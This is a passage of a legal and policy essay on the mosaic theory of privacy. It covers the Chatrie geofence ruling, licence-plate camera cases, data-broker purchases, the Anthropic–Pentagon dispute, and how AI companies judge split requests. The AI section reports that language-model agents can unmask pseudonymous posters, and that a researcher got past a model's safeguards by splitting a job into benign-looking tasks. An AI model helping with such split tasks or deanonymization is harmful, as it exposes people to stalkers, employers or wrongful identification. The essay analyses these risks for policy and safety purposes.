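Even a short period of location data can be revealing. Kagan borrowed Justice Sotomayor's list from *Jones* of trips people consider private, including those to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer. Police with a GPS device have to wait for a suspect to make such a trip, but with Location History they can start from the clinic, a gun show or a political rally and ask who was there.

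Whether the Fourth Amendment applies also does not usually depend on how much officers find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In the *Katz* wiretap case, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. Kagan also quoted an old rule that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts, whatever it turns up. The government had conceded that even two hours of tracking would probably be a search if it followed someone into a home, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know this before they look at the data.

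That avoids the problem in *Maynard*, where the answer depended on what the data happened to show.

Kagan's most important argument is that police with access to a man's complete history can choose, years later, the two hours that matter, whereas police who follow him for two hours see only what he happens to do in that time. A limit on hours would reduce the data police receive but not what they could find out, because they would use the hours where they expected to learn most. She called the time limit "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers".

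The government relied on *Knotts*, where officers had used a beeper to follow a car for hours. Kagan answered that *Knotts* concerned a much simpler device, had left more powerful devices for later cases, and covered only public roads. People also carry phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. The limit to public roads matters a great deal for licence-plate cameras, which record only roads.

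### Footnote 9

In a footnote, Kagan listed the questions that a grace period would raise, and she used them to reject a threshold for phone records. Kerr had asked very similar questions in 2012, though he used them to reject the mosaic theory.

One question is whether the threshold would be two hours, six hours, a day or six days. Another is when a new period would begin. Under a six-hour limit, an officer might request a suspect's movements for the whole morning, leave out half an hour at lunchtime, and request another six hours for the afternoon. The last is whether each agency would get its own allowance. Federal and state officers could both have investigated the Midlothian robbery, and each might have claimed a separate six hours.

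These gaps could make a limit nearly worthless. An officer who keeps splitting a search this way gets 6 of every 6.5 hours, or 92% of a person's movements, for as long as the requests continue. Two agencies that take turns get all of them.

A legislature could answer these questions by allowing, for example, six hours per person in any thirty days, counted across all agencies. But somebody would have to keep a running total for each person, as a clinic with a privacy budget does for its dataset. Google could do this for its own records, since it answers every request for them, but it could not count what officers had obtained from Apple, Uber or Snapchat, which had also received geofence warrants. The footnote therefore shows that a limit would be awkward to administer, but not that it would be impossible. The argument about selection is stronger because it would apply even to a limit that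 everybody obeyed.

### Regulating every access

Kagan protected the data because the government could reach all of a phone user's movements, a power she compared to "a virtual panopticon". Although this reason concerns the data in aggregate, her rule applies to each request separately. Police conduct a search whenever they obtain data from such a database, whether they ask for two hours or two years of it.

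This sets the threshold at zero. If even the smallest request is a search, an officer gains nothing by dividing a large request into small ones, and nobody has to track the total. According to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, Kerr had proposed a similar rule after *Carpenter*, under which police conduct a search if they learn any fact from a kind of record that *Carpenter* protects. David Gray and Danielle Citron had also wanted courts to judge a technology by the surveillance it makes possible.

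A rule of this kind needs someone who can approve searches, and under the Fourth Amendment magistrates do this by issuing warrants. Without warrants, a threshold of zero would bar the police from using location data at all.

The drawback is that officers need a warrant for harmless requests too. A detective who checks whether a missing hiker's phone was at a car park at noon is conducting a search. Courts will excuse the lack of a warrant in an emergency, and Kagan said her ruling did not change that. There is also some evidence that officers can manage the requirement. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, so many officers were already getting warrants before the Court ruled that these requests were searches.

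### The other opinions

Gorsuch would have asked whether the data belonged to Chatrie. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which he took to mean personal property. In its user agreement, Google described the data as the user's information, let users edit, export or delete it, and promised to protect it from others. Virginia law treats computer data as property. On this reasoning, Chatrie owned something like an electronic diary, and the police searched it when they made Google look through it.

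This approach also avoids counting, because one page of a diary is as much its owner's property as the whole book. But it would do little to protect people whose movements somebody else records. A driver has no contract with a company that photographs passing cars, and cannot edit or delete the pictures.

Gorsuch also asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could lawfully have followed him for the same time. Kagan would answer that, once the robbery had happened, an officer could not have gone back in time to follow him, or followed everyone else near the credit union. This explains why the database is more powerful than an officer, but it does not show that the particular facts the police learned were any more private, so Kagan's rule has to rest on the database's power.

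Alito had written in *Jones* that four weeks of tracking was surely a search, but he now wrote that two hours was "surely" too little. He would have kept *Carpenter*'s seven-day threshold. He pointed out that the circle had been drawn around a credit union, a public place, and that most Google account holders had not turned on Location History. If the data showed someone inside a private place, he would have excluded that part and kept the rest.

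He conceded that a limit on time raises the questions in footnote 9, but he argued that *Carpenter* had made them unavoidable. In his view, Kagan had only changed the line judges must draw, because they would now have to decide which databases are like Location History instead of how many days of data are too many. Card payments can show which doctors and political groups a person pays, yet the police can still obtain bank records without a warrant. He asked whether they would now need one for a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments.

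Alito is right that a line remains, but this one is more useful. Once a court decides that a database is protected, every officer knows that before making a request. The Court gave no test, however, for which databases qualify. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but dissented because she thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google.

### What the warrant has to say

The Court left open whether Chatrie's warrant was valid and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the police had shown probable cause at each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each step precisely enough.

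The first step raises the question of whether a warrant may cover everyone who was near a crime. Chatrie compares such a warrant to a general warrant, the open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The government replies that it asked Google for specific information and had good reason to think it would help solve the robbery. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi ruled that warrants for every phone connected to a cell tower were general warrants, according to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026).

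At the two later steps, the officers chose whose movements and names to see, and the warrant said only that they would "attempt" to narrow the list. Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least these two steps were unlawful. The officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. They then chose nine phones, three of which were tracked to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

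So the amount of data still matters, but at a later stage, when a magistrate has to consider how large an area and how long a period a warrant may cover. The police must justify the amount before they get the data, whereas under a grace period nobody would review a request below the limit.

Chatrie may gain nothing from winning. The Court did not consider the good-faith exception, which a majority of the Fourth Circuit had thought applied to him, and Alito put his chances of excluding the evidence at virtually zero. Alito also objected that the method at issue was obsolete. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The ruling still governs phone location records that other companies keep, though it concerned data police had demanded and did not discuss data agencies buy.

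### Licence-plate cameras before and after *Chatrie*

A licence-plate camera photographs each passing car and records its plate number, the time and the place. Flock Safety connects these cameras into a network that police can search. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that in May 2025 officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for one woman after what they said was a self-administered abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her life.

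Before *Chatrie*, courts had consistently allowed such searches without a warrant. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, two Virginians sued over their city's network of nearly 200 cameras, which had recorded their cars hundreds of times (Farivar, 2026, *Angry Norfolk residents lose lawsuit to stop Flock license plate scanners*). A judge initially let the case go ahead, saying that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), whose lawyers represent the two. But in January 2026, days before the trial, a federal judge dismissed it. According to Smalley's summary of the reasoning, the cameras recorded cars at fixed points on public roads and did not track drivers constantly, so they did not capture the whole of anyone's movements.

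In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr describes the first ruling he knew of after *Chatrie*. It came in September, in *United States v. Riley*. Police investigating two kidnappings had checked the cameras of two California cities and obtained four photographs from each. The federal trial court found that nobody could reconstruct the defendant's complete routes from these photographs, even with help from other sources, or learn about his family, politics or religion. It concluded that the police had not conducted a Fourth Amendment search.

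On 1 October Judge Sara Hill, in Oklahoma, reached the opposite result in the case of Melisa Kyle. In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy saw Kyle's car change lanes without signalling. Because it had a California plate, he searched Flock's national database and saw that it had travelled widely. He then stopped her, searched the database further and asked her about the places where cameras had recorded the car. When he searched the car, he found a large quantity of methamphetamine. The ruling, as quoted by Sanders, says his request had returned a month of data with "more than fifty sightings across multiple states".

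Hill excluded the drugs. She accepted that the cameras reveal less than a phone does, but held that they become a constitutional problem when police can passively record a person's whereabouts over a long period and use the record for any purpose. She answered the argument that Kyle had been on public roads by saying that phones also move through places where people can see their owners.

In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. After her ruling, a defendant accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked him to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis wrote that the system provides "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" and collects nothing unless a car passes a camera. Hill had warned that a growing network could come to resemble a fleet of drones over a city. Lewis replied that a court must decide on the present facts,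 not on what Flock may be able to do later.

| Case | Data at issue | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | Nearly 200 cameras in one city, hundreds of sightings of the plaintiffs' cars | No |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | Four photographs from each of two cities | No |
| *Kyle* (October 2026) | Over fifty sightings in a month, in several states | Yes |
| Alabama case (November 2026) | A query of the plate-reader database | No |

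A spokesman for Flock said that Hill's ruling went against the overwhelming weight of authority. By contrast, Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional, and notes that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for such systems. Lewis ruled two weeks after that article appeared. None of these trial-court decisions binds other judges.

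### Counting sightings or counting cameras

*Riley* and *Kyle* could both be right if the amount of data matters. Eight photographs from two cities show that a car was near certain places, while fifty over a month show a pattern of long journeys. Justice Rehnquist had left "dragnet-type" practices for future cases in *Knotts*, and both judges used his phrase. Hill thought Flock searches were approaching such a practice, while the judge in *Riley* thought eight photographs were not one.

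The number of locations is a poor guide, however. The fifty sightings of Kyle average fewer than two a day, while Location History would have recorded about 21,600 positions in a month. Yet a few sightings on main roads can show that someone drove from California to Oklahoma. And the plaintiffs in Norfolk lost although cameras had recorded them many more times than they had recorded Kyle.

A threshold based on sightings also conflicts with the rule that a search's legality is settled when it starts. An officer who types in a plate number does not know whether four photographs will come back or four hundred. A usable limit would have to apply to the request, for instance by restricting it to one city and one week. That would raise the questions in footnote 9 again. The deputy in Oklahoma searched the database before and after he stopped Kyle, and the police in *Riley* searched two cities separately.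 If each request were limited to one city, an officer could still follow a car across the country by searching one city after another.

The alternative, which the Massachusetts court described in *McCarthy*, is for a judge to count the cameras and decide whether the network as a whole can follow people closely enough to require a warrant. If it can, every search of it would need one, as *Chatrie* requires for phone records, and if it cannot, as with four cameras on two bridges, no search would. The judge would still have to decide how many cameras are enough, but only once for each network, and regardless of what the police find out about a particular driver.

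Lewis's objection to speculating about the future has less force against this approach, because a judge can examine the network as it stands, and a national search of 83,000 cameras had already taken place. His argument about public roads is stronger. *Chatrie* distinguished *Knotts* partly because people carry phones into private places, and road cameras do not follow a driver indoors. But five justices in *Jones* thought that a month of GPS tracking on public roads was a search in most investigations, and Baltimore's planes recorded only what people did outdoors.

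Courts therefore still judge scattered public sightings in aggregate, and it is hard to see how they could protect drivers otherwise. Hardly anyone thinks an officer should need a warrant to photograph one car on a public road. If drivers have a privacy interest here, it exists only in the collection, so a judge has to consider the collection as a whole. Of the two ways to do this, judging the network is better, because police cannot avoid the rule by making smaller requests.

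Appeals courts may soon choose between them. The plaintiffs' appeal to the Fourth Circuit in *Schmidt* was pending in early October. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard argument on plate readers in *United States v. Slaybaugh* on 29 July and had not ruled by mid-September. In a draft article, *The Fourth Amendment After Chatrie*, Kerr sees good reason to expect the Supreme Court's decision to make courts reconsider how the Fourth Amendment applies to these systems.

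Neither approach addresses what Tokson calls the strong form of the theory. An officer can look up a few licence-plate sightings in a small network, obtain a month of bank records and read someone's public posts, none of which counts as a search. Together, these sources may reveal as much as the data in *Chatrie*. No single database contains the combined information, so a rule about database access does not cover it, and no court adds up what the officer has learned from each source.

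## AI does the assembling (2022–2026)

Combining sources used to take skilled people a long time, so a detective could do it for only a few suspects, and the lack of a rule for combined sources mattered less. The same limit protected official secrets from any foreign service with too few analysts to read everything the American government published. Language models now do much of this reading and matching for a few dollars per person.

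### From posts to names

Early privacy research on language models mostly examined whether they repeat personal details from their training data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied what a model can infer about people from text it is given. They found that models could infer personal attributes on a scale not achieved before. Neither removing identifying details from the text nor safety training reliably prevented this. They also warned of chatbots that draw personal information out of users through seemingly harmless questions.

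Inferred traits narrow the search for a person's name, as the district, the profession and the Tuesday train did for the intelligence official. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the name itself. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a description of each user based on the user's posts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

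In other tests, a system had to find a person's second account or profile in a fixed pool. The researchers could set it to answer only when its confidence in a match was very high.

| People sought | Where | Found | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | Open web | 67% | 90% |
| 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews | Open web | 27% | 82% |
| 987 people with LinkedIn profiles | 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
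| 5,000 Reddit users, from posts at least a year apart | 10,000 Reddit histories | About a third | 99% |
| 9,781 Reddit users, from their opinions on films | 9,781 Reddit histories | 3% | 99% |

On the LinkedIn test, an older method without language models found 0.1% of people at the same accuracy. The result for the scientists is the least certain because the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

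Each web search cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name for a Hacker News user cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The researchers think a human investigator could need hours for the same work. If an investigator charged $150 per account, 10,000 accounts would cost $1.5 million, which hardly anyone would pay. The agent would do it for at most $40,000, so a company that would once have paid to unmask one critic could now try to unmask all of them.

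The film test also shows how harmless opinions can identify someone when combined. With accuracy set at 90%, the system found 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their history, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A larger pool of accounts makes people only somewhat harder to identify. As the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people identified at 90% accuracy fell from 68% to 55%. The researchers extrapolate that it would still be about 45% with a million accounts.

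Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. Their evidence supports this for people who write a lot about their work and lives, but it is weaker for people who try to stay hidden, because the study used forum accounts whose owners had linked them to LinkedIn and so were making little effort to hide. The researchers acknowledge this bias, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for ordinary accounts.

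If they are right, the agent's answers would be less reliable for careful users. It named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users. If it also did so for 7% of careful users but correctly identified only 20% of them, about a quarter of the names it produced would be wrong. Such mistakes endanger people who never wrote the posts, if an employer or a stalker trusts the answer.

An AI company can train its models to refuse such work, but this defence is unreliable. Before this study, a researcher named Li had identified six of 24 scientists from the same set of interviews. According to Lermen and colleagues, Li got around the model's safeguards by splitting the job into tasks that each looked benign, the same method that can be used to get around a limit on police tracking.

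### Data that anyone can buy

Besides people's posts, records of their movements, purchases and web browsing are available from data brokers, whose customers include government agencies. In January 2022 a panel of outside advisers reported on this market to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 American intelligence agencies. ODNI released a declassified version of the report in June 2023. In ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023), the director, Avril Haines, said the agencies were considering the panel's recommendations.

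The ODNI panel (2022) considered purchased data clearly useful to intelligence agencies but warned that "large quantities of nominally 'public' information can result in sensitive aggregations". For example, an agency could use phone location or advertising records to identify everyone who attended a protest. The panel observed that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices or to keep a perfect record of what they read. Smartphones and web tracking have produced much the same result without a government order.

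Sellers often describe the data as anonymous, but buyers can restore the names using other purchased data. The panel cited *The New York Times*, which in 2019 examined more than 50 billion location records from 12 million phones. Using public information, its reporters identified people within minutes and followed President Trump's movements through a member of his Secret Service detail. They did this before modern language models existed, so AI mainly adds speed and scale to the matching of structured records like these. For ordinary writing, AI makes large-scale matching possible for the first time.

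The panel found that agencies' rules for purchased data were out of date. The rules treated anything the public could buy as publicly available, like a newspaper, and therefore as one of the least intrusive sources. Because agencies are supposed to prefer less intrusive methods, the rules in effect encouraged them to buy data. The rules ranked collection methods by how intrusive they usually are, which is a poor guide when one purchase can cover a whole population and may invade privacy more than a wiretap on one suspect.

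The panel recommended that agencies first list the data they had bought, which earlier attempts using procurement records had failed to do. Without such a list, an agency cannot judge what its purchases reveal together. The panel also wanted agencies to assess the volume and sensitivity of data before buying it, and again when they found a new use for it. In a later statement, ODNI (2024) accepted that data people often see as "not especially sensitive on its own" can raise serious privacy concerns when aggregated.

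### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

None of this created a warrant requirement. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported in March that federal law did not limit what the government can do with commercially available data. *Chatrie* did not change this in June, because it was not about purchases. An agency may still be able to buy months of movements for thousands of people without a warrant, even though an officer now needs one to get two hours of a single suspect's movements from a phone company.

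The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use such data for intelligence. The ODNI panel took no position on whether this was correct, but suggested several arguments that might support it:

- The third-party doctrine may still apply to some of the data, as it does to bank records.
- *Carpenter* may not cover intelligence work, which courts sometimes treat as a special need.
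- The seller may be able to consent to the sale, as one occupant of a house can let the police in when the other is away.

*Chatrie* weakens the first argument as applied to phone location records, because the Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to them. The argument from consent is harder to assess. A housemate who lets the police in also lives there, whereas a broker usually has no relationship with the people in its files, most of whom do not know it exists. But a broker can refuse a sale, an option Google did not have when served with a warrant.

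Agencies also argue that foreign governments and private companies can buy the same data, so a ban would leave American analysts knowing less than their rivals. The Defense Intelligence Agency also had some internal limits. It kept the locations of phones in the United States in a separate database, which staff needed permission to search. Agency officials, rather than a judge, gave that permission five times over two and a half years.

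Anyone can buy the data, so it threatens official secrets as well as privacy. The panel cited a Duke University survey in which three of ten large brokers advertised that they could supply data identifying military personnel. Refusing a FOIA request for an officer's name does not stop a broker from selling data on the officer's movements.

### A rule that counts

The government has dealt with foreign buyers by setting numerical limits. In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Justice Department to restrict deals that give "countries of concern", such as China, Russia and Iran, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The resulting rule took effect in 2025 and covers sales by data brokers and vendor, employment and investment agreements that give access to the data. It applies to dealings with those governments and with "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries.

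The thresholds below were current in August 2026, according to the online edition of the regulation, the eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). Data is "bulk" if it covers more than the number shown.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and facial images | 1,000 people |
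| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

Removing names or encrypting the file makes no difference. Given how easily reporters and AI agents have restored names, this is a sensible choice.

The regulation also adds transactions together. Suppose an American app company sells a Chinese firm the locations of 400 phones in January, another 400 in May and another 400 in September. No single sale reaches the threshold, but the third brings the total over the preceding 12 months to 1,200 phones, so the data then counts as bulk. For data sales, the regulation settles questions like those in Justice Kagan's footnote 9 by specifying a number, a rolling 12-month period and a separate count for each pair of seller and buyer.

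Because each seller's sales are counted separately, ten unrelated American companies could each sell the same buyer the locations of 1,000 phones, giving the buyer the locations of 10,000 phones without any count passing the threshold. To prevent this, the government would have to count all sales to each buyer, and each seller would need to know what the others had sold. Separate privacy budgets for the same person have the same weakness.

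When a file combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Health data on 1,500 people is far below the threshold of 10,000. If the seller adds the locations of 200 of their phones, the threshold drops to 1,000 and the combined file counts as bulk, although neither part would alone. A company can apply this mosaic rule without predicting what a foreign analyst might discover.

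For identifiers, the regulation uses something close to the added-association test for classified compilations. A Social Security number alone does not count, but one linked to a name does. A list of home addresses does not count unless the seller's description adds a sensitive connection, for example by saying that the addresses belong to active-duty officers in Howard County, Maryland. Describing them as the homes of people who watched most of a television series would not make the list count.

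This test considers only what the buyer and seller disclose to each other as part of the deal, so a foreign intelligence service that already knows which addresses belong to officers can buy the plain list without revealing what it knows. The Justice Department had little choice but to write the test this way, because an American company cannot know what other data its customer has.

The thresholds are also based on how many people a file covers, not how much it reveals about each of them. A full year of movements for 1,000 phones falls just below the limit, while a single position for each of 1,001 phones exceeds it, even though the first file is much worse for each person in it. The regulation does cover "government-related data" in any amount, which reduces the risk for the people a foreign service would most want to follow. Any fixed number will produce odd results near the limit, but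 companies can at least know the limit before they sell.

By restricting foreign access, the government has accepted that harmless-looking commercial data can become dangerous in bulk. The rule does not stop American agencies from buying the same files.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 this gap became part of a dispute between the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited, among other things, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the other restrictions but kept these two.

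Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but pointed out that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he wrote, can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

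This applies the mosaic theory to a contract. If each purchase is lawful and the law never considers the purchases together, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes does not rule out using it to compile a file on everyone. Anthropic wanted the contract to take account of the purchases as a whole, because the law did not.

The company was also concerned about reliability. It told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a problem even for an official who had no wish to build such files.

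The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If he was right about the law, the restriction would have barred only what was already illegal. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Intercepting millions of private calls without warrants would be illegal, but Amodei was writing about purchases, and buying millions of location records may be legal.

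The department's better argument was that elected officials and courts should decide what surveillance is allowed, because they are answerable for surveillance law in a way that a company is not. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. The phrase "mass surveillance" also sets no threshold, so the two sides could have disagreed over whether a search covering 500 people was allowed. But a supplier may normally decide what it sells, and the department could buy from somebody else. Anthropic also could not technically enforce its restriction or directly see how the department used Claude.

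On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated the first statute. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she still examined its reasons. They consisted of a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also backed away from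 its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivering them.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off, but the restriction existed only as written terms.

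The D.C. Circuit, which reviewed the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an armed conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Katsas reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

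On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the case is about the department's power to exclude a supplier, so even a win for Anthropic would not settle whether agencies may buy Americans' data and have an AI system combine it.

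## Judging AI assistance by the request or by the whole (2025–2026)

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic knew who its customer was and had a contract that named the forbidden uses. AI companies know much less about most of their users. They receive a series of requests, sometimes with a reason that nobody can verify, and must decide whether to judge each request on its own or judge the whole project it may belong to.

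### Four requests about a ministry

Suppose that over six weeks one user asks an AI system for four things:

- an explanation of how the interior ministry is organised;
- a draft emergency decree;
- a staffing plan for the ministry's senior posts;
- a broadcast schedule for a new government's first three days.

A newly elected government's transition team might ask for all of these. So might a novelist who wants the documents in a political thriller to look real, or a historian working out how a failed coup was supposed to unfold. A group planning to seize power unlawfully might also ask for them. Each request on its own is ordinary office work, and the ministry probably publishes its structure on its website.

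People have already split harmful projects into ordinary-looking requests, as Anthropic reported in November 2025 after investigating a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude.

Looking at the four requests together does little to distinguish the transition team from the plotters. Few users ask for all four, so the combination strongly suggests that this user is thinking about a change of government, but both groups are doing that. If 300 people in a country are preparing a lawful transition and three are preparing a coup, and both groups are equally likely to make these requests, the odds that the user is preparing a lawful transition rather than a coup remain 100 to 1 after the requests.

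The details can shift those odds. A decree that postpones the next election indefinitely fits plotters better than a transition team, but it fits a thriller just as well. A staffing plan that replaces real, serving officials fits the transition team and the plotters, but a novelist has little use for one. Each detail has an innocent explanation on its own, but few innocent explanations fit a user who asks for both. A reviewer would have to read the documents to notice this, because a list of their topics would not show it.

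### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both use them in training. Anthropic issued the current version of its document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on 21 January 2026. For borderline requests, *Claude's Constitution* suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find, so the model should give it. But some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the help to hurt others.

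They add that thinking about responses as policies can also help when users "might attempt to split a harmful task" into parts that look innocuous. If the 1,000 imagined people have sent only the question about the ministry's structure, nearly all of them are harmless and the model should answer. The exercise can catch a split task only if the model imagines 1,000 people who sent everything in the conversation so far. The wording supports that reading, since the model is supposed to consider everyone who might plausibly send a given "context".

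A user's stated intent to do harm can also affect how a model should treat his later requests. A model should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he wants to kill his sister with it. Askell and colleagues think the model may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he claims to have been joking.

On political power, they set an absolute ban on helping any group to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control". The ban is meant to decide only "a small number of flagrant cases", in which the model knows it is helping with such a seizure or thinks it quite likely, so a model that drafted the broadcast schedule without recognising a plot would not break it. In less obvious cases, the model should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts and the press can still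 check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

These questions suit the ministry case because the answers would separate the transition team from the plotters, but a model can rarely answer them from the requests alone. Anyone can claim to have won an election, and a real transition team may have good reasons to keep its plans confidential. Askell and colleagues accept that secrecy is not always a bad sign, and argue that a user who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. Assigning responsibility this way is fair to the model but does not prevent the coup.

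OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec*. The version of 27 October 2025 rules out using the company's models for "persecution or mass surveillance" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that these red lines are unchanged in the version of 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is meant to help models exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. It is organised around five values, including harm minimisation, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as keeping to firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

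The October 2026 version also has a new section on context which, according to Newsroom America, explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a person's intent. The 2025 version already told models to assume, where plausible, that earlier context was still relevant when a user might have changed the subject. OpenAI wrote that rule to help models decide which instructions still apply, but following it also makes a model more likely to connect four related requests.

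Mowshowitz mentions a new note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating work or acting indirectly. This rule covers the model splitting up a task, but not its user doing so. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The ministry case is difficult because the same words can come from four kinds of people.

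Usage policies apply to customers, not models. Anthropic's revised policy was due to take effect on 12 November 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *禁止虐待Claude* (2026). A company can enforce such a policy by comparing several conversations and then closing an account, but a model that sees only one of those conversations cannot make that comparison. Askell and colleagues similarly note that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and they tell the model that it need not act as the last line of defence.

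### Naming what the whole reveals

The added-association test for classified compilations requires an official to identify a connection that no single item reveals and to record the reasons. A safety reviewer applying this test to the four requests could write that the decree cancels an election and the staffing plan replaces serving officials before any new government could lawfully take office. A colleague could check that statement against the documents, and the user could answer it. Writing only that the requests resemble preparations for a coup would not meet the test.

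The comparison holds for the documents themselves but not for the user's purpose. A table of deliveries reveals when a radar station will open, whoever reads it. The ministry documents are dangerous only if somebody means to use them, and the reviewer has to infer that. An official also has the complete table, whereas the reviewer has a series of requests that may be unfinished. After the second request there may be nothing to write down, and after the fourth the system has already given its help. Showing the reasons to the user is also risky, since a plotter would learn which detail to leave out next time.

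Arvin Quist objected to classifying compilations and thought officials should instead find the one item that makes the rest dangerous and protect that. In the ministry case, that item is probably the decree. A model that reads the draft closely can refuse to write an indefinite postponement of elections for real use, whatever else the user has asked for. This removes much of the need to judge the requests as a whole, but only in projects that have such an item, and some harmful projects consist of many equally routine tasks.

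### Taking the safety team's word

A company could instead let its safety team block a user and say only that the requests look like part of a harmful project. The arguments for this also persuaded judges to defer to intelligence agencies. The team sees patterns that an outsider does not, an explanation might teach people how to avoid detection, and a coup is hard to undo.

An AI company has less excuse for vague explanations than an intelligence agency, however. The CIA had to guess which facts a foreign service already held, but the company has the user's requests and can point to the ones it considers worrying. A FOIA requester can ask a judge to demand a better explanation, while a blocked user may be able to appeal only to the company that blocked him.

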